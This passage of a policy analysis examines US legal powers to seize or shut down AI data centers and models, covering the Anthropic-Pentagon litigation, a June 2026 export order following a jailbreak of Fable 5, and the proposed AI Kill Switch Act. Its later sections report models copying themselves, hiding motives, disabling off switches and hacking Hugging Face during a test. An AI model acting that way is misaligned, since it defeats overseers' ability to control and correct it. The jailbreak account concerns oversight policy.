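2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events.
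3. When the action goes against the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. Congress had set other procedures for such disputes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants during strikes.

Truman also had more legal authority available than a president has now. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, although Truman's lawyers thought the procedure too slow for the crisis. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A provision of the 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but only to produce what the military ordered.

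A developer fighting the seizure of its data center would therefore argue that Congress had deliberately given up the requisition power, which would put the case in Jackson's third category. The government would reply that no one in 1953 was thinking about runaway AI, so the case belongs in the second. It could also cite Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman but accepted that a grave emergency might justify a president acting alone where Congress had provided no procedure. The developer probably has the better argument in ordinary circumstances. But if there were strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe, a judge might well be reluctant to order the machines switched back on.

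Timing would favor the government more than it did in 1952. Truman had to hold the steel mills until the labor dispute ended, whereas a president could stop a training run in the first hour of a seizure and defend the decision later. A court could order the site returned, but it could not give back the lost time. If officials had deleted the model weights, the court might not be able to restore those either.

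### Compensation and staff

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, even temporarily. The government seized the Pewee Coal Company's mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made it pay for losses caused by running the mine.

A data center would cost much more. Based on Cleanview's estimate of AI data center revenue, a 100-megawatt site brings in $80 million to $100 million in 30 days. That would be a reasonable starting point in a dispute over a month's rent. The federal government could afford that amount, but a court might also have to value a lost training run or an abandoned product.

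Ordering a data center to close could be cheaper for the government than seizing it. The gold mine owners sued over the 1942 closure order, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines or used them. A developer would try to argue that the case doesn't apply because it arose in wartime. Still, the decision gives officials who only want the computers shut off a reason to order a closure instead of a seizure.

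Seizing a data center also requires people who understand the site. Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer had such people when he seized the steel mills in 1952, because the companies' managers and workers stayed on. Federal agents could secure a data center's doors, but they would need technicians who knew its backup power system and network engineers who could find every outside connection. To learn whether other copies of the model existed, they would probably need the developer's administrators and passwords.

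If the developer rented its space, the building's owner could supply some of this help. An unwilling developer that owned its site might tell its staff to stay home. Switching off the power and generators takes less expertise than keeping thousands of chips running, so a government that only wanted to stop the site could use a smaller team. It would still risk missing a network link or destroying evidence about where the model had gone.

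### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against a frontier developer to get fuller use of a model, not to stop one. The lawsuits that followed still give some idea of how judges might treat urgent action against an AI company.

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a version of Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, the Pentagon began pressing the company to allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

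At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Rozenshtein wrote the next day that both sides had respectable arguments about the Act. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model with the same weights, and that the allocation power let the president set the conditions. Anthropic could argue that Claude without restrictions was a product it had never sold, and that the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. He thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, because that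 looks more like demanding a new product and might violate the company's freedom of speech.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. Hegseth did not carry out the Defense Production Act threat. Rozenshtein and the California court both pointed out that this threat, which implied that Anthropic's technology was essential to national security, was hard to reconcile with the designation.

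Criticism of the designation included an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, which conceded that Claude raised some worries about vendor reliability but found that Hegseth had gone beyond what the law authorized. In court, the Justice Department retreated from Hegseth's announcement, saying the measures would not stop military contractors from using Claude for other work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

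The Pentagon had made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It also found that the Pentagon had misused the procurement statute, which is aimed at sabotage by an "adversary", and had given the company no proper chance to respond.

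The appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation made under the other statute (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

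The majority held that this second law required no bad motive, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant to punish a contractor for openly enforcing its own terms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes both opinions. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree to do so.

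For a president considering a shutdown, the most useful difference between the rulings is over whether the government can act before hearing the company's objections. The California court found no urgency that could excuse acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. The Washington majority accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear the company's objections afterward. A president might therefore be able to stop a model before holding a hearing, but the order would be much easier to defend in court if the government already had evidence of the danger.

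In the California case, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it on its own systems. Anthropic therefore could not have carried out an order to shut down those copies, and the Pentagon or its contractors would have had to switch them off.

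## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic show?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, and within five hours the company had cut off every customer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials relied on export law alone and took no action against hardware.

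### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for defensive security work and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test those safeguards before the launch.

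Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Senior officials met on Friday morning and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The two sides disagree about the next few hours. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only "after begging them for hours to work with us", but a person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging, only the deadline (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export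 Controls on Anthropic*, 2026).

The 90-minute figure comes from anonymous people on Anthropic's side, and the company's public statements do not mention it. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), describe it as the time Anthropic had to obey the letter. According to Axios's timeline, though, that deadline passed nearly three hours before the letter arrived.

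Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, and asked for more time and information. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

### What the letter covered

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, as Commerce often does for chip sales to China. Such a letter takes effect as soon as it arrives, without a published rule or a period for public comment. This one required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

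In export law, a "foreign person" is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. Anthropic could therefore still serve Americans at home under the letter, but it could not tell which users those were. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could not tell from a billing address in Ohio whether the customer was a citizen, or whether a business customer had Canadian programmers. Applying for a license for each foreign customer would have been hopeless for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so Anthropic chose to switch the models off for everyone.

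The terms of the letter were narrower than their effect:

| Activity | License needed under the June 12 letter? |
|---|---|
| Serving either model to users abroad | Yes |
| Serving foreign nationals in the US who are not permanent residents | Yes |
| Giving such foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff access | Yes |
| Serving US citizens and permanent residents at home | No, but Anthropic stopped doing so |
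| Internal use by American staff | No |
| Moving the model weights between two US data centers | No |
| Selling Anthropic's older models | No |
| Training a new model in the US | The letter's published terms do not forbid it |

The weights row depends on the meaning of "in-country transfer." HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that the term means passing an item on within a foreign country, so it does not cover a move from Texas to Ohio. Lutnick did not order Anthropic to delete anything, and the company had the same access to its chips and power supply on Saturday as on Friday.

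The ban on foreign staff applied inside the company. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that it might keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. In a real loss of control, officials would want those researchers working on the problem.

### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public on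 July 1.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding work. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly.

### The reasons officials gave

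In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter contained no specifics.

Officials said more when they spoke anonymously. One told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, which might take a few weeks.

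Relations had also soured before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given officials a list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

The jailbreak may have been minor. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the claim is right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little they could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, a security executive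 to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. But David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications, but BIS can issue an is-informed letter without them, so it can act quickly and nobody outside Commerce has to check the evidence first.

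One of the provisions Lutnick used allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". In a June letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same statute sets out for identifying such technologies.

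### Is using a model an export?

The main legal doubt is whether someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export is a considerable stretch. The deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, code or design, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

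BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing power is not an export also suggests that it lacks power over remote use. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) takes the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can sometimes work backward from ordinary software to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

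Rozenshtein considers two narrower theories. Model weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees. Individual answers might also be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the answers.

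The second provision Lutnick used also fits the order poorly. It concerns military intelligence users tied to a set of named countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including British and Japanese customers. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible but uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and also raised free-speech objections.

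No judge has ruled on the order's legal basis. Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian programmers, sued on June 23, saying the loss of Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that had represented Legion. A president could therefore use the same legal theory again, and even a weak one may hold for long enough in a dispute that lasts only days.

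### Political pressure or security?

Some observers suspect the administration wanted to hurt a company it disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had been fighting Anthropic since February, wrote two days after the order that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw the company out, according to Fortune (2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or trying to crush Anthropic.

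Sacks said the earlier feuds had nothing to do with the order. The government did lift it after Anthropic made a technical fix, and soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. A real worry and an old grudge could both have contributed, since officials who already distrusted Anthropic had less reason to accept its assurances.

### A licensing system in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory approval of new models. It directed agencies to set up a "voluntary framework" under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human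 Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. An analysis of the order in Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory system without supporting legislation.

OpenAI felt the effect two weeks after the letter, on June 26, when it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad release around July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

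Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that outsiders still did not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent support for the argument. But Kessler came close to conceding the point when asked what would make the next developer cooperate. He told the House committee that companies were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

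"De facto licensing" is a fair description of the system for the most capable models. A developer may legally release one without asking the government, but it now risks receiving a letter like Anthropic's on launch day. The system lacks the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that usually make licensing predictable. In August a group of senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" in a letter released by the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish technical criteria under a temporary category in its control list, so developers would know in advance which models worry the government.

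The framework would help little with a runaway project. It applies before a public release, so it would not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

### Why it worked so quickly

The letter came about a day after Jassy's warning, and Anthropic's staff turned the models off less than five hours later. Lutnick could not have done this himself, because only the company and its cloud providers had the controls.

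Anthropic refused to withdraw the models when officials asked, but complied once a legal order with criminal penalties required it. It said publicly that the order was wrong. It also had a lot to lose. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, and it had filed to go public, which would be very difficult while openly defying the Commerce Department.

If Anthropic had kept serving the models, officials would have had to prosecute it, ask a judge for an injunction or turn to its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Fable 5 through their clouds, so Commerce could also have sent them letters. Those companies would probably have obeyed, but each would have needed time to find and stop the right machines, and Anthropic could have gone to court in the meantime. A developer willing to give up its customers could have complied fully with the letter and kept running the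 model on its own projects, with American staff.

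## What would the proposed shutdown laws change?

In June 2026, Commerce officials used an export rule to get two models taken offline because no statute clearly authorized them to order a shutdown. Lawmakers have since proposed several bills that would. The most detailed is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Congress has not passed any of these bills.

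### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company must meet three tests to be a "covered entity":

- It operates a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices.
- It makes that technology available to others, for example through a website or a programming interface.
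- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expected few companies to reach it.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules and update the definitions every year.

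The bill lists four kinds of "covered incident":

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down the model.
- The model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

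None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

After an incident, the homeland security secretary could order the company to take any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary would act through CISA's director and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would verify that it had, inspecting the site if necessary.

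The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order within 60 days in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Nothing in the bill prevents the court from suspending an order while it hears the case. The bill also sets no expiry date for orders.

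### Hard cases

The definitions are very broad for models already on the market and leave large gaps elsewhere:

| Case | Could the secretary order a shutdown? |
|---|---|
| A widely sold model turns off its own monitoring to finish a task | Yes, even if it harmed nobody |
| Amazon's researchers find a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Probably not, since finding a jailbreak is not one of the four incidents |
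| OpenAI's models hack Hugging Face | Doubtful, because they did it during a test |
| An unreleased model gets out of control at a company that sells other models | Unclear |
| An unreleased model gets out of control at a company with nothing on the market | No |
| A stolen model runs on four rented servers | Only by an order to the original developer, which does not control the servers |

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic order and the OpenAI hack, but it fits neither very well. OpenAI said its models attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, so the bill's exclusion for testing may cover the attack. The government could argue that a test is no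 longer in a controlled environment once the model breaks into someone else's computers. But only the definition of red-teaming mentions a controlled environment, and the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined. Congress could fix this by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

Whether the law covers unreleased models depends on how a court reads the three tests. All three refer to the same technology, and a model that a company keeps to itself has no outside users or sales, so a narrow reading would exclude it. On a broader reading, a company already covered because of a public model must be able to shut down any of its covered models, including unreleased ones. That reading would cover the internal models of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not those of a developer that sells nothing.

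The same question applies to new models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Commerce acted, so it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. On the narrow reading, no model would be covered until the January after its release, which the sponsors are very unlikely to want. CISA could probably settle the question when it updates the definitions, because the bill directs it to consider which companies' work matters for national security.

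The Texas developer training a dangerous model in its own data center would be hard to stop even if the bill covered it. The secretary could act only after an incident, and the actions listed in the bill do not include stopping a training run. Government lawyers would have to argue that the power to "shut down" a technology extends to one still being built.

### How much a fine of $20 million a day would hurt

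A company that disobeyed a shutdown order would face a civil fine of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune summarized in December. The fine would take about 15 percent of that:

$50 billion ÷ 365 = $137 million a day

$20 million ÷ $137 million = 0.146

OpenAI would take in enough revenue to pay each day's fine in about three and a half hours. If the forbidden model produced more than 15 percent of the company's revenue, keeping it online would bring in more than the fine, before counting the expense of running it and the customers who might leave. The smallest company the bill covers has revenue of $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day, so the same fine would be almost 15 times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this mismatch.

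The other fine, for breaches such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, is at most $2 million a day, which is about 21 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The secretary could impose either fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill has no criminal penalties, whereas the June letter to Anthropic threatened them.

The bill's provision for lawsuits may matter more than its fines. The secretary could refer a violation to the attorney general, who could ask a federal judge to enforce the law. Disobeying a shutdown order would be a violation, so the Justice Department would have a clear legal claim, which it now lacks, against a developer whose model has not yet helped break another law. The judge could then order the company to stop and hold it in contempt if it refused.

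### The rival proposals

The other proposals range from a required off switch to a ban on the most advanced AI:

| Proposal | Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Developers keep a shutdown capability, and the homeland security secretary can order them to use it after an incident | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |
| S. 5417 | Requires AI kill switches | Introduced in the Senate |
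| Bill by Representative Thomas Kean Jr. | Requires AI kill switches | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | The government can block the release of an unsafe model | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Bans superintelligence and temporarily pauses advanced AI development | Announced on September 23 |
| California recommendations | State officials can order an emergency shutdown | Published on November 18; the legislature would have to act |

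Any federal bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu told CNBC in August that his bill needed to pass this year (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

The Senate draft would let the government block certain models before they reach the public, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft's terms, based on Reuters interviews with aides and a lobbyist. Developers would also have a "duty of care", meaning they must design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators were still arguing over who would test the models. The power to block releases might not help with models that are already public or that their developers never intend to release.

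The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban would let the government act against a developer before anything had gone wrong, but officials would still have to find the project and show that the law forbade it.

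California's plan began with an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18. The order gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to state law, including a way to require kill switches. It did not itself require a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required kill switches two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026).

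The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would fill some gaps in the federal bill. Independent testers would examine models throughout training and development, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house. The state could also limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut those systems down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

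California legislators can introduce bills from December 7. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, so the state could serve orders on them there. A developer might still argue in court that California cannot close a data center in Texas. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so if it and a California shutdown law both passed, the federal law might replace the state's shutdown power with a power over releases only.

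### Who would have to act on an order

A shutdown order works only if it goes to someone who controls the right machines. In *AI Kill Switches* (2026), Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sort possible shutdowns by "intervention level", from chips and buildings up through communications to software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organizations with technical control over that part of the system.

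Colgan and colleagues order the steps from precise to blunt, but according to the CSET account, both kinds exist at every level. For example, a network company can block one internet address or cut the connections among many, and a data center operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

The best level also depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can restrict access to its programming interface or block the criminal's internet address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, officials may need owners who have never worked together to take several broader measures at once. Feldgoise and colleagues list what officials would first have to find out: where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who has the power to do that and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

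The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government power over only some of these owners. It would cover developers, and it might cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft as hosts of other companies' models, if they earned enough from them. It would not cover cloud providers that only rent out chips, colocation companies, network carriers or electric utilities. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. That criticism is a little unfair to Lieu and Moran's bill, which requires working controls and an inspection afterward, but it is correct for every level beyond the companies that offer the model. To stop an escaped copy, officials would still have to rely on voluntary help, a search warrant or a court order.

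### A switch that attackers could use

Opponents' main technical objection is that a kill switch is itself a security weakness. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let outsiders exploit that access. O'Grady, a cybersecurity policy analyst, expects attackers to look for the AI switches too.

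The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it sounds. The chip gave the government a way into private messages, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill would leave the controls with the company, which would carry out a shutdown order itself. O'Grady concedes that the chip threatened secrecy, while a shutdown switch threatens availability. Anthropic took two models offline in an evening, which shows that developers already have such controls. There is still a real risk that an intruder or someone with a forged order could use them to take down a service that millions of people rely on. Requiring several employees to approve a shutdown would make that harder, but it would also slow down a legitimate one.

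Supporters mostly answer that control makes AI more useful. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law now guarantees that companies can shut their models down. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters favored requiring that ability. These points explain why the bill has support in both parties, but they don't address the danger of intruders.

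### Harm to services that depend on the model

A shutdown could also do damage. O'Grady warns that AI agents are becoming part of banking, power grids and water systems, which would all suffer if a model suddenly disappeared. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

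The bill tries to make the response gradual. CISA would have to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Switching would help a hospital or a utility only if it had tested the replacement beforehand, because users would not get a warning until the secretary had issued the order.

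O'Grady also asks why a foreign government would rely on American AI agents that Washington could switch off. But the June order cut off foreign users without such a law, so voting down the bill would do little to reassure foreign governments.

### Vague triggers and political abuse

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk officers, objects that current proposals leave open what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether anyone has tested the procedure. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) similarly finds it "dangerously unclear" who would use these powers, on what, and when.

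Lieu and Moran's bill does name the official in charge, but its definition of an incident is very loose. It includes a model pursuing an unintended goal, which could describe an attack on the power grid or a coding assistant deleting a file its user wanted to keep. If nearly every large developer had such incidents, the secretary could choose which company to punish. This is a realistic worry after the California ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

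The bill has some protections against abuse. An order must be proportionate, the secretary must report it to Congress, and the company can go to court. But nobody outside the executive branch has to approve an order in advance, and the first appeal goes to the official who issued it. Congress could require a judge to approve each order within a few days of its being issued, which would still let the secretary act immediately in an emergency.

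The sponsors' best reply is that officials have already shown they will act without a suitable law. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and his bill offers more of both than the letter Anthropic received in June. But the bill would not repeal any existing power, so an administration that wanted to hurt a developer could still use export controls if the new law's conditions were not met.

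### Models and companies that resist

Another problem, raised in Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, is that a capable model may know it could be switched off and try to prevent it. Models have already tried copying themselves elsewhere, hiding their motives and disabling the off switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, cites similar behavior in controlled tests as a reason to pass it. The bill would allow the secretary to order a shutdown in response to such resistance, but the company's controls might no longer work by then. The bill does not expressly require companies to practice a shutdown or to keep a switch that the model cannot reach. CISA could add both requirements in its rules.

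The company itself may also resist a shutdown. DW notes that the law would still depend on private, profit-driven companies to cooperate. The secretary could fine an unwilling developer, and the attorney general could take it to court, but the bill does not authorize federal agents to enter the data center and turn off the computers.

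## What powers do the EU, the UK and China hold?

The European Union can make a developer withdraw a model from the European market, but it has no direct power to switch off a computer. British ministers could use emergency law to take over a data center, and the Chinese state owns the power grid and the land under every city. All three have limited physical leverage over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because most of the chips those companies use are in the United States.

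Legal powers can look impressive without anyone ever having used them, so the table lists the two separately:

| Government | Strongest formal power | Closest recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Telling a developer to withdraw a model, backed by fines | Requests for information since August 2026 |
| Netherlands | Blocking a company's decisions under a 1952 law | The chipmaker Nexperia, September 2025 |
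| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations to requisition property or ban an activity | None, but Parliament passed a law in one day in 2025 to control a steelworks |
| China | Directing state-owned utilities, withdrawing licenses, requisitioning property | Cutting power to cryptocurrency data centers in June 2021 |

### What the European Commission can do to a model

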